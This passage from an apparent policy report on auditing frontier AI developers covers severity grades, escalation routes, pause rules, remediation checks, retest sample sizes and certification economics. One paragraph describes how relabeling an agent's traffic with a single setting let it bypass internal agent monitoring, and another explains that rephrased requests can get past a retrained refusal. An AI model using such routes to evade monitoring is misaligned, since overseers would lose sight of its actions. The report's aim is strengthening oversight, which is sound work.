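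| Unacceptable Performance | The NRC is no longer satisfied that the plant is safe | The plant may not operate |

Besides inspectors' findings, these results include performance indicators that plants report, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. According to AI Analytics, fewer than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation is green, and reaching three puts the plant in the second column. The NRC designed the thresholds so that crossing any of them would have a similar meaning and lead it to consider a similar range of actions. A white finding about emergency sirens should therefore get about as much attention as a white finding about pumps.

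These thresholds can change. In 2026 the NRC revised its definitions of white and yellow inputs after a change in enforcement policy, so a plant's column this year may not be comparable with its column in 2024.

For most of the matrix, the NRC responds to bad results with more inspection. This works well when a regulator doesn't yet know how extensive a problem is. It also costs the operator money, since plants pay for the NRC's inspection hours. AI auditors could copy this approach by tying the assurance level of the next audit to the result of the last one. A developer with one open top-grade finding, or three middle ones, would have to accept an audit at the next level up, with access to more records and staff. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, moving from the first level to the second would add at least $400,000.

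A hired auditor can't order this, because the developer could hire someone else. A state could write it into law, or a customer could require it in a contract.

### Four routes for an assessor inside the company

Assessors who work inside a developer may find problems that need fixing before a report is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one from March 2026, when a member of METR's staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic that the system labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and let the agent bypass the monitoring entirely. Publishing this immediately would have shown others how to do it, so the assessor needed to first tell someone who could fix it.

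The paper sets out four options for escalation:

1. no formal procedure;
2. a designated senior employee responsible for safety;
3. an independent oversight body, such as the board of directors;
4. a government body.

One proposal would make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As these assessments mature, particularly serious or unresolved concerns would go to government if the other routes have failed.

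The order makes sense for a fault in monitoring software, because an engineer can fix it and a state official can't. It works less well when the employee who receives the report is part of the problem. At the imaginary developer, that might be the manager who approved the March handover. Under the Illinois Act's rules on internal whistleblowing, officers and directors receive disclosures at least every quarter, but if an employee has accused one of them, that person need not see the disclosure. An assessor's contract could include a similar rule.

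It is also hard to know when a route has "failed", because a company can always promise a fix next month. The contract should therefore set time limits, perhaps three working days for the senior employee to act on a top-grade finding and two weeks for the board, after which the assessor may go to the government.

The contract has to state that right explicitly. Illinois's whistleblower protections apply to employees who work on these risks, not to outside assessors. The Act does require the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. But these generally involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, so an untested model that hasn't hurt anyone would not qualify.

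### Automatic consequences or discretion

A regulator can fix the consequence of each grade in advance or decide case by case. Fixed consequences are harder to bargain away. If every top-grade finding leads to a pause, a chief executive who wants to avoid one can only ask the regulator for a different grade.

Unfortunately, companies will ask for exactly that. Three of the mines described earlier escaped a pattern notice after staff downgraded some of their citations. The incentive to seek a downgrade grows with the gap between the consequences of two grades. Suppose a middle grade costs the developer $1 million in repairs, and a top grade automatically takes its main product off the market for three months, at a cost of $300 million. The top grade would then cost the developer $299 million more, and the auditor would know it. Many auditors would find a reason, sometimes a good one, to choose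 the middle grade.

Discretion over the consequence removes that pressure, because an auditor can call a finding serious without shutting anything down. It also lets a regulator consider facts that the rules didn't anticipate. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator had good reasons for its decision. For example, roughly half of the inspections that FDA puts in its worst class don't lead to a warning letter. Some of those firms may have had a meeting or an import alert instead, and others may have avoided a letter because they had good lawyers.

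Combining automatic consequences with ones that someone decides seems better than using either alone. The first consequence should be automatic, quick and fairly small, and anything larger should need a decision. If the most severe grade led to a seven-day pause that cost the developer $20 million, the developer would have much less reason to fight over the grade than if a larger consequence were automatic. During that week, somebody other than the auditor would decide whether to extend the pause.

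The NRC can depart from the response its matrix prescribes, but it treats this as a formal deviation, which needs a written reason and approval from the agency's most senior staff official.

### The shortage exception

Automatic consequences are hardest to apply when they could cause a drug shortage. The FDA considers medical need and the risk of a shortage when deciding what to do about a plant, and it has repeatedly let sanctioned plants keep supplying some drugs.

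In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious failures, including shredded quality records, at an Indian plant owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals. The company made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug. It stopped production, and hospitals began to run short in early 2023. FDA put the plant on import alert that June but exempted drugs that patients would have struggled to get elsewhere. ProPublica reported in 2025 that FDA had made similar exemptions for more than 20 foreign factories since 2013.

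For a patient with cancer, this can be the right decision, because going without cisplatin is a known and serious harm, while a dose from a badly run plant will probably be fine. But the policy protects the plants that patients depend on most. Their owners know this, so a company that is one of two suppliers has less to fear from an inspection than one of ten.

FDA's figures on delays offer only weak evidence of the exception. For drugs on the shortage list, the median time to an import alert was 187 days, compared with 159 overall, while the median time to a warning letter was 178 days, slightly less than the overall 183. But FDA reports the same two medians for a group of generic drugs with little competition, so both sets of figures may come from the same few plants. The figures also don't identify the drugs FDA exempted or the plants it decided not to sanction.

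A regulator would probably be tempted to treat a widely used AI model the same way. Hospitals, banks and government offices may have built their work around it, and they would complain as soon as it was paused. The developer would also argue that foreign competitors wouldn't have to stop.

The case for an exception is weaker for an AI model than for cisplatin, though. Many customers could switch to a competitor's model within days or weeks, and the developer could often put the previous version back into service, while repairing a drug plant or building another can take years. A restriction on a model can also be narrower than a ban. If the untested danger is cyberattacks, the developer could stop the model from running code on outside systems and keep the rest of the service available.

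The risks of an AI model can also fall on people who don't use it. A patient who takes cisplatin from a sanctioned plant gets both the benefit and the risk, but if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model. A regulator that counted only the inconvenience to customers would leave these victims out.

Some exceptions would still be justified, for instance where a hospital system depends on one model and has no tested replacement. Regulators should set the conditions for exceptions before they need them. They should publish each exception, stating the use it covers, the extra safeguards that apply and the date it ends. The severity grade should stay the same, because lowering it would make the most widely used models seem to have the mildest findings.

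### A ladder for three grades

These rules could fit the three-grade scale proposed earlier as follows. The time limits are guesses that would need testing.

| Grade | Automatic | Needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Note in the report; repair before the next audit | None |
| Middle | Publication; report to the board; repair within 60 days | Blocking the next model launch if the repair is late |
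| Top | Report to the senior safety employee and the board within a day; notice to the state; seven-day pause in using the affected model | Extending, narrowing or ending the pause; suspending a certificate; a fine |

A repeat finding would keep its grade but get the consequences of the next row up. Blocking the next launch is the closest equivalent to the FDA's refusal to approve new drugs from a bad plant. Like that refusal, it takes nothing away from current users, so a regulator is more likely to go through with it. But it doesn't address a danger in a model already in use, so the top grade needs the pause.

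For the imaginary developer, the unsigned memo would lead to a note. If the late incident reports got the middle grade, the previous year's identical finding would move them up to the top row. No single model caused that failure, so there would be no model to pause, and the automatic consequence would be reports to the board and the state. The skipped test would lead to a seven-day pause if nobody could show that another safeguard was working. Running the test might take less than a week, and a low score would be a good reason to end the pause early.

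Until a law provides for a pause, the developer has to agree to it by contract. A company may well refuse, or accept the pause only if it can choose who decides whether to extend it. An auditor who can't get the pause should at least insist on the right to tell the board and to publish the finding.

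## Checking that a finding has been fixed

A repair deadline does little unless somebody checks the repair. *Closure* is the auditor's or regulator's decision, based on evidence, that a company has fixed a finding. Before that, the company responds in writing, looks for the cause, makes a change to remove it and gathers evidence that the change works. Someone independent then tests the result. Regulators of drugs, online platforms and accounting firms have detailed rules for parts of this process. The independent test is the hardest part to copy for AI, because a developer can train a model to pass the auditor's old test without removing the underlying weakness.

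### The written response

Drug firms don't have to respond to the list of observations that FDA investigators leave after an inspection, but draft guidance from March recommends that they do so within 15 business days (FDA, 2026). If a response arrives in time, FDA plans to review it in detail before deciding what to do. FDA won't ordinarily delay a warning letter for a late response.

FDA introduced this deadline in 2009. According to FDA's *Review of Post-Inspection Responses* (2009), some firms had been sending one response after another, sometimes over many months, and FDA delayed warning letters while staff reviewed the responses. An AI developer could stall an auditor in the same way.

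Complicated problems take longer than three weeks to repair, so FDA accepts a plan with dates for them. An executive with the authority to allocate resources should sign the response. It should assess the risk from drugs already on the market, give the cause of the problem, list completed and planned repairs, describe any interim protection, and explain how the firm will check that the repairs work. A firm that disputes an observation should send its data. In the case of the imaginary developer that skipped the cyberattack test, engineers are already using the model, much as patients use drugs already on the market, so the developer's response should cover what the model could reach in the meantime.

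The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to respond publicly to their audits. If an audit is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt an implementation report, which sets out how it will act on each recommendation or why it won't. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers 352 obligations across five services. The auditor, EY, reached a negative conclusion on 21 of them, and Google reported that it had already fixed 18. EY assessed 11 of those fixes during the audit. Google made the other seven after the audit period, and the only evidence for them in the report is Google's own statements.

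Two findings about translations show how much these entries can differ. Until late April 2025, Google published one set of Google Maps terms in only three of the EU's 24 official languages. It then added the rest, and EY tested the new versions and confirmed they complied for the last five weeks of the audit period. On YouTube, 24 of 33 sets of terms lacked at least one translation. Google published the missing translations of one set and linked to two of them, which readers can check. For the other 23 sets, it promised to assess the policies and take measures "to the extent necessary and appropriate". That commits Google to very little, though it also said it was working to EY's deadline of 28 February 2026.

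All 21 conclusions stayed negative, including those that Google had already repaired, so the failures remain on record.

### Public responses to AI evaluators

Frontier developers generally have no duty to answer outside evaluators finding by finding. The best evidence on how often they do so in public comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They examined 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

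| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings, based on empirical evidence about an identifiable model or developer, that may pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met significant-risk criteria set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

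To be counted as responding to a finding, a company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

Under this strict definition, a finding counts among the 154 without a response even if the company fixed the problem but announced only "improved safeguards", or kept the repair secret because describing it might help attackers. The lack of a public response therefore doesn't show that the company did nothing. If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings, and the public record would be the same. The 25 public responses don't prove that the problems were fixed either, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

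The study also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. On this evidence, a developer that ignored an evaluator had little reason to expect an order from a regulator.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations they will adopt and how, and then report their progress. Evaluators working inside the company would list the outstanding recommendations in their own reports at least every quarter. If both sides identified each finding by the same number, researchers could separate the findings that a company says it has fixed from those it disputes and those it never answered.

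### Finding the cause and judging the repair

Running the missed cyberattack test in April supplies the missing result, but it doesn't stop the next team from skipping a test. To prevent that, the developer has to find out why the test was missed, and its first explanation may be wrong. FDA warns that fixing the most obvious cause is often not enough, and that a firm that tests only its first theory may never investigate the real cause. In one of its examples, a firm finds that it cleaned a piece of equipment improperly, and employees reveal that they clean other equipment the same way. The firm should then investigate all of that equipment and every drug made on it.

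At the imaginary developer, the obvious explanation is that a manager forgot. If the access system let engineers use the untested model anyway, the company should check every other model that went through that system. FDA also suggests that a firm find out why its own quality staff didn't catch the problem before inspectors did. The developer should likewise ask why its own staff didn't catch the problem during the weeks when engineers were using the model.

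Accounting regulators have a useful set of questions for judging a proposed repair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) describes five criteria that its staff apply when a firm says it has fixed a weakness in its quality control:

- **Change:** does the repair differ from what the firm was already doing?
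- **Relevance:** does it address the specific criticism and, where the cause was unclear, did the firm analyze it properly?
- **Design:** is it suited to the problem and broad enough to cover all of it?
- **Implementation:** how much of it was in operation by the deadline?
- **Effectiveness:** has it worked or, if it's too early to tell, should it?

Suppose the developer proposes a training course on its release rules. The course is a change, and it is relevant if the manager didn't know the rule, but its design is weak because a trained manager can still hand over an untested model. PCAOB staff are similarly skeptical of training alone when a criticism recurs. They also check whether a firm's employees have to use a new tool.

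The firm has 12 months from the date of the inspection report to satisfy PCAOB's board that it has addressed the criticism, which stays out of the public version of the report during that time. Staff review the firm's evidence and make a recommendation, and the board decides. If the board decides against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for a review. Unless the commission overturns the decision, PCAOB publishes the criticism. It also keeps a public list of firms that failed to satisfy the board in time, according to PCAOB's *Remediation*.

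This gives firms a strong reason to act, and the board does carry out the threat. On 1 September, PCAOB (2026) published previously withheld parts of two inspection reports because of unresolved quality-control problems. But if a firm satisfies the board in time, the public never sees the criticism. Reasonable progress can be enough, and strong efforts can count in a firm's favor even if a later inspection finds the same type of deficiency. So the problem behind a criticism that stays private may not have been fixed. The process may change, because PCAOB (2026) has asked an outside group for advice on modernizing inspections, including remediation.

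Twelve months of secrecy would be too long for frontier AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, three more models could be released before the public learned of a weakness in how the company tests them. A short delay makes sense for technical details that would help an attacker, but the existence and grade of the finding can be public from the start.

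### Why the retest needs new cases

Developers often respond to a finding about a model's behavior by retraining the model on examples of good answers. If the requests in those examples closely resemble the auditor's, the model may learn to refuse that particular wording but still comply when someone asks for the same thing differently. Repeating the auditor's original requests can't reveal this, as in the earlier example of the disguised cyberattack requests.

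The auditor should run the old requests first, because if many of them still fail, there is no need to go further. The auditor should then write new requests that nobody at the developer has seen. These should differ from the old ones in the ways that real requests differ, such as language, length and the task the user claims to be doing. The auditor also has to test the version that customers or employees use, with its filters switched on if the developer relies on them.

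A repair can also break something else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the retest be proportionate to the problem and include checks for related regressions, meaning things that worked before the repair and no longer do. For example, a model retrained to refuse cyberattack requests might also refuse to help a hospital's security team find weaknesses in its own network. The auditor can check for this with legitimate requests that look like the dangerous ones.

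### How many new cases

Suppose the auditor runs *n* new requests and the model fails on none of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

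The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| New requests, all without failure | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 150 | 1.98% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Thirty clean results are far too few to show that the model meets the developer's 2% limit on disguised cyberattack requests. The auditor needs at least 149 requests if the model never fails, 236 if it fails once, and 313 if it fails twice.

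This is a higher standard than the one for recording a new finding. Three failures in 200 requests would not produce a new finding, but the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 4%. If an earlier audit had shown that the model exceeded the limit, the auditor could reasonably keep that finding open and run more requests.

A small retest can also be unfair to the developer. A model with a true failure rate of 1% is well within the 2% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 150 requests without a failure. With 1,000 requests, the auditor could allow up to 12 failures and still conclude that the rate is below 2%. The same model would then pass about 79% of the time. The auditor and developer should agree on the number of requests and the number of failures allowed before the retest, so that neither tries to change them after seeing the result.

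The formula assumes that the requests are independent and represent those the model will receive. Three hundred requests could be 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways. If the wording makes no difference to the model, the auditor has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Attackers also look for the requests that work best, so their success rate may be much higher than the bound. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a year if people make 100,000 such requests.

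Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A model that fails exactly 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 149-request test by luck. If the developer can retry with fresh requests, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. The auditor should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

### Retesting a procedure

Samples this large aren't possible for a finding like the skipped test, because a developer may launch only four models a year. Four launches in a row without a skipped test would still leave an upper bound of 53% on the rate of skipping.

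It is better to test the control directly. The developer says it has changed its access system so that engineers can't use a model without the required test results. The auditor could register a harmless dummy model with one result missing, see whether the system blocks it, and repeat this for each other required test. The auditor can learn a lot from one attempt per test, since software of this kind should respond the same way every time. The auditor should also try a model with an outdated result and find out who can override the block. After that, the records of the next real launch will show whether people use the new system.

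The people who retest a repair should not be the ones who designed it. An internal audit team could retest the lowest-grade findings if it reports directly to the board, as Gomez and colleagues describe. An outside auditor should retest anything more serious, preferably one who doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

### Closing and reopening the finding

FDA formally closes a warning letter by sending the firm a close-out letter and posting a notice on its website. According to FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), the firm must first have made the corrections and FDA must have verified them, usually through a follow-up inspection. There must also be no sign of other significant violations. Rogers explains in *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification* that FDA may turn to the court actions described earlier if inspectors find that the corrections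 are missing or don't work.

FDA aims to send the close-out letter within 65 working days of having the information it needs, but the whole process can take far longer. For example, it sent a warning letter to Leiter's, a company in San Jose, in February 2016, reinspected the site in June 2017, and sent the close-out letter in 2018 (FDA, 2018).

Some of the exceptions in FDA's manual would suit AI audits well. FDA sends no close-out letter if a violation can't be corrected. Similarly, a developer can't undo the weeks when its engineers used an untested model, though it can prevent another such lapse. An auditor could record that the developer has removed the cause and leave the original finding in place. A firm's statement that it has stopped an activity may also not be enough for FDA to close a case. Likewise, retiring the model named in a finding shouldn't be enough to close the finding,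 at least until the auditor has tested the model's replacement. FDA is also cautious about corrections to websites because a firm can reverse them at any time, just as a developer can switch off a filter.

The closure record should name the model version, the evidence, the number of new cases, who did the retest and anything still unresolved. If the developer disputes the result, Kalkar and colleagues would send the technical questions to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original audit, and would keep unresolved issues visible in the record. If the developer doesn't respond, the finding stays open and the auditor can use the escalation routes described earlier.

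The auditor should reopen a closed finding if later evidence shows that the repair never worked, and send the developer back to look for the cause, as FDA advises firms to do when their own checks fail. How often the auditor should recheck a repair depends on what the developer repaired. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about governance to last longest and assurance about a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, because models and the methods of tricking them keep changing. The auditor should therefore retest a repaired refusal with every new model, and sooner if someone discovers a new way around it. A yearly check may be enough for a repaired approval rule, unless the company reorganizes the team that applies it.

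## How much a pass can tell when nearly everyone passes

Companies that fix the problems auditors find will usually pass in the end, so a mature audit system may pass almost everyone. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all these companies deserve to pass or the auditors hardly ever fail anyone, regardless of what the audit turns up.

### Two audits with a 98% pass rate

Call a developer sound if a perfect auditor with full access would pass it. Let *p* be the share of developers that are sound, *a* the chance that a sound developer passes, and *b* the chance that an unsound one does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a developer is sound (*S*) if it passed:

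P(*S* | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The bottom of the fraction is the overall pass rate. Here are two invented audits where it comes to 98%:

| | Lenient audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers that are sound (*p*) | 80% | 98% |
| Sound developers that pass (*a*) | 99% | 99.5% |
| Unsound developers that pass (*b*) | 94% | 25% |
| Overall pass rate | 98% | 98% |
| Chance that a developer is sound if it passed | 81% | 99.5% |
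| Unsound developers per 1,000 passes | 192 | 5 |

A pass in the lenient audit raises a customer's confidence from 80% to about 81%, and a pass in the strict one raises it from 98% to about 99.5%. Both increases are small, but the strict audit removes about three-quarters of the customer's doubt, while the lenient one removes about 4%.

When auditors pass 98% of developers, a pass can't reassure a skeptical reader much, however skilled the auditors are. If the reader believes that 20 developers in every 100 are unsound and only two fail, at least 18 unsound ones pass. Even if both failures were deserved, the chance that a passing developer is sound would be 80 out of 98, or about 82%, up from 80% before the audit. To convince this reader, the auditors would have to fail more developers, or more unsound developers would have to improve before the verdict.

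Nobody knows *p*, *a* or *b* for frontier developers. A published pass rate gives one equation with three unknowns, so outsiders need other figures to tell which kind of audit produced it.

### The limit in bits

Information theory gives another way to see the problem. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If a share *r* of companies pass, the result of one audit carries on average at most this many bits:

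*H* = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂ (1 − *r*)

An audit result gives readers, on average, 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and about 0.14 bits at 98%. At the 98% rate, a failure gives 5.6 bits but happens only once in 50 audits. Each of the other 49 results is a pass, which gives about 0.03 bits because readers expected it.

An audit reaches the limit only if its result depends entirely on whether the developer is sound. Both invented auditors make mistakes, so their results fall below it. The strict audit gives about 0.08 bits of information about soundness, and the lenient one gives about 0.01. The same limit applies when nearly everyone fails, as with the overall opinions under the Digital Services Act.

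The limit applies only to the one-word result, pass or fail. A report that lists which of 50 requirements a developer failed, and how badly, can give far more information. Bits also don't measure the stakes, and catching one dangerous developer in 50 could easily be worth the cost of all 50 audits.

### What developers change before the auditor arrives

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but an audit requirement can change it. Suppose only 60% of developers now run every safety test they promise. A state announces audits, and by the time the auditors arrive, 98% of developers do. The auditors then pass nearly everyone, so a customer learns little from any one verdict, even though the law has worked well. To detect the improvement, somebody has to record how developers behaved before the requirement existed.

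In Albano and Lizzeri's model (*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, 2001), a certifier gives buyers more information, which gives the seller more reason to make good products. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers had full information.

The size of the incentive depends on *a* − *b*, which is how much being sound raises a developer's chance of passing. Suppose a failed audit would cost a developer $100 million in lost business. Becoming sound raises its chance of passing by 74.5 percentage points in the strict audit, which is worth $74.5 million, and by five points in the lenient audit, which is worth $5 million. A developer that needs $20 million of repairs would therefore make them only if it expected the strict audit. So a lenient auditor can't easily defend a high pass rate by saying the audit led developers to improve, unless they expected a stricter audit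 than they got.

### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal almost nothing

An honest certifier can also have a financial reason to pass nearly everyone. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

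For example, suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Each seller knows what its own product is worth, but buyers don't, so they pay the average of $50. A single certifier then offers, for $50, to certify any product worth more than $0.

1. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless and pay nothing for it.
2. A certificate rules out only the very worst product, so buyers still pay $50 for a certified one.
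3. A seller that buys the certificate receives $50 and has paid $50. It would also end up with nothing if it refused, so it may as well buy.

The certifier collects $50 from nearly every seller, and buyers know no more than before. Celik and Strausz (2026) analyze a version of this argument in *Informative Certification* and conclude that such a certificate extracts money without creating value.

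The certifier would earn much less if it published the exact worth of each product, because sellers of poor products would not pay to have them exposed. With these numbers, the most profitable flat fee would be $25, and only sellers with products worth more than $50 would pay it. The certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per seller in the market, a quarter of what it would earn from the nearly empty certificate.

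*The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier that could charge more for a better certificate could reveal everything and earn just as much. If it has to charge everyone the same flat fee, it can reach that profit only by grouping good and bad sellers together. In this model, the Illinois ban on tying an auditor's pay to the results would lead to vaguer certificates. That is a weak argument against the ban, because the model leaves out the possibility that a certifier sells a false result, which is the main thing the ban is meant to prevent.

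### When coarse grades inform more

In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) model a certifier that wants only to make the public's estimates of company quality as accurate as possible, and find that even this certifier should withhold some detail. The certifier measures quality perfectly and chooses what to publish. Each company knows its own quality, the public knows only how quality varies across companies, and applying costs every company the same.

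If an auditor publishes exact scores, a middling company gains too little from its score to justify applying. If the auditor publishes only "pass", the same company shares the reputation of the better companies that passed, so it applies. The public loses some detail about the best companies but learns something about many others.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cost of applying equals the value of 40 points of quality. The formulas then give the results below, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

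| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Typical error in the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 29 points |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 21 points |
| "Pass" for 50 and above | Top 50% | 14 points |
| "Pass" from 40 to 80, exact scores above 80 | Top 60% | 10 points |

Grouping some scores together always beats giving every company its exact score, but the advantage depends on the cost of applying. If applying cost only 10 points, exact scores would leave a typical error of less than 3 points, while a plain pass would still leave 14. As the cost approaches zero, the best scheme gives nearly every company its exact score.

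In this model, companies that would fail know it and don't apply, so every applicant passes. When the pass mark is 50, the certificate still provides a full bit of information because it separates the better half of the industry from the worse half. For a voluntary certificate, the information formula should therefore use the share of all eligible companies that hold it. If 50 of 100 companies apply and all 50 pass, the 100% pass rate among applicants is a poor measure of how useful the certificate is.

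Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument applies only when companies can choose not to be graded. They found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five of these gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. This pattern matches what the theory predicts, though five mandatory labels is a tiny sample and governments may like detail for other reasons.

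### Developers that choose and pay their auditors

Neither model was built for frontier AI, and some of the assumptions fit badly.

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier has all the bargaining power, while AI auditors are small organizations with a few very large clients. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to get access to its future models, which may pressure them to avoid damaging findings. An uninformative pass in frontier AI would therefore more likely come from an auditor afraid of losing a client than from a monopolist charging for a worthless certificate.

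In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency would go to another. Competition probably helps if the public can see how strict each auditor is and companies can't hide bad results. Otherwise, it can reward the most lenient auditor.

The case for coarse grades is also weak for the Illinois audits. They will be mandatory, so the state doesn't need to attract developers with a vague verdict. Even a $600,000 fee, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit, is only 0.12% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law starts to apply. Staff time and the exposure of secrets may burden a developer more than the fee, but it can't opt out of the audit to avoid them. The auditor also has to explain each material deviation, so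 the report must contain more than a one-word verdict. A plain pass is easier to defend for a voluntary certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001.

Both models assume that companies know their own quality, but an AI developer may not know whether its new model can carry out a cyberattack until somebody tests it. Celik and Strausz study sellers with this kind of partial knowledge. Their monopoly certifier sells packages with different tests at different prices, and a seller's choice reveals what it already believes about its product. But the certifier supplies too little new test evidence, and in their main example it supplies none. Good sellers gain the most from an informative test, so if the certifier included one in the cheaper package, it would have to give up profit to keep them from choosing it. If AI auditors faced similar incentives, they would check a developer's paperwork thoroughly but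 run too few new tests, which is a reason for the law or the contract to specify the tests.

*Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) shows that a monopoly certifier can have a reason to reveal more when buyers have their own rough estimates of quality. AI customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly tell whether its developer skipped a safety test, so this effect probably won't help much with frontier audits.

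Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification informs buyers more when the seller pays for it than when the buyer does, because buyers can then take a missing certificate as a sign that the seller has something to hide. This is a reason to have developers pay for audits, but a mandatory audit removes most of the signal because developers can't decline it, and the auditor still has a reason to please the client.

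Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat system for AI, with a common fund whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators is promising, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend any one model yet.

### Five figures to publish with the pass rate

Suppose two audit programs each gave a verdict on 100 companies and passed 98. These invented figures would tell them apart:

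| Figure | Useful program | Empty program |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 60 | 98 |
| Withdrew before the verdict | 0 | 20 more companies |
| Top-grade and middle-grade findings fixed before the verdict | 75, at 38 companies | 0 |
| Passes overturned when another team repeated 20 of the audits | 0 | 4 |
| Serious incidents in the next year, per 100 companies | 1 among those that passed, 8 among similar unaudited ones | 8 in both groups |

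A low pass rate on first attempts suggests that the auditors find problems, but those problems may be minor, so the program should also publish the severity grades of the findings that companies fixed. A high rate doesn't prove that the auditors are lenient, because companies may have fixed problems before the audit started.

**Withdrawals.** If 20 companies left the empty program before the verdict, its 98 passes came from 120 starts, a pass rate of 82%. A company that replaces its auditor halfway through, or drops a product from the audit, should also count as a withdrawal. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) finds that the best scheme for a profit-maximizing certifier is one in which only some sellers learn their own quality and disclosure is partial. A seller that learns its quality is low can then stay silent and look like one that never learned its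 quality. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole show, in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's summary, that when companies are unsure of their own quality, as AI developers often are, it can matter whether the public learns of failed attempts.

The program should publish, by grade, the findings that clients fixed before the verdict, with the date of each repair. Otherwise an auditor could warn a client informally, wait for the repair and record a clean first attempt. Readers would then miss the best evidence that the audit had done some good.

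**Repeat audits** give the most direct evidence about *b*. In the lenient audit from the start of this section, about 19% of the developers that passed are unsound. If a second team that never missed an unsound developer re-audited 20 of those passes, chosen at random, the chance of overturning none would be about 1.4%. For the strict audit, it would be about 90%. Kalkar and colleagues suggest also checking evaluators by mixing simulated cases into their routine work without telling them which are simulated. An AI auditor could get a set of records with a known fault, such as a release approved before the test ran.

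**Later incidents.** Incidents at companies that passed need to be compared with those at similar companies, since a company with a hundred times more users will have more incidents even if it is more careful. Honest companies may also report more of their incidents. A certificate can also attract less trustworthy applicants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

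Frontier AI has too few developers for some of these figures to mean much at first. If all six signatories of the White House accord passed an audit, that would fit a true pass rate of 98%, but a true rate of 80% would give the same result about a quarter of the time. Repeating whole audits wouldn't help much, because there would be only six to repeat. A second team could instead recheck 20 requirements that the auditor had marked as met at each developer, 120 in all. If 5% of those entries were wrong, independently of each other, and the team could recognize the errors, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding none.

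## Evidence from certificates that almost everyone gets

Some real certificates have pass rates close to the invented 98%, and for several of them people have later checked how informative a pass was. The best records are for hospitals. A US hospital must meet federal safety conditions to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and about four in five hospitals show that they do through a private accreditor. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) counts how often accreditors refused accreditation. For restaurants, Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examines more than 700,000 hygiene inspections.

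| Certificate | Period | Number assessed | Favorable result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital accreditation | Fiscal 2021 | 1,186 surveys | 98% | CMS |
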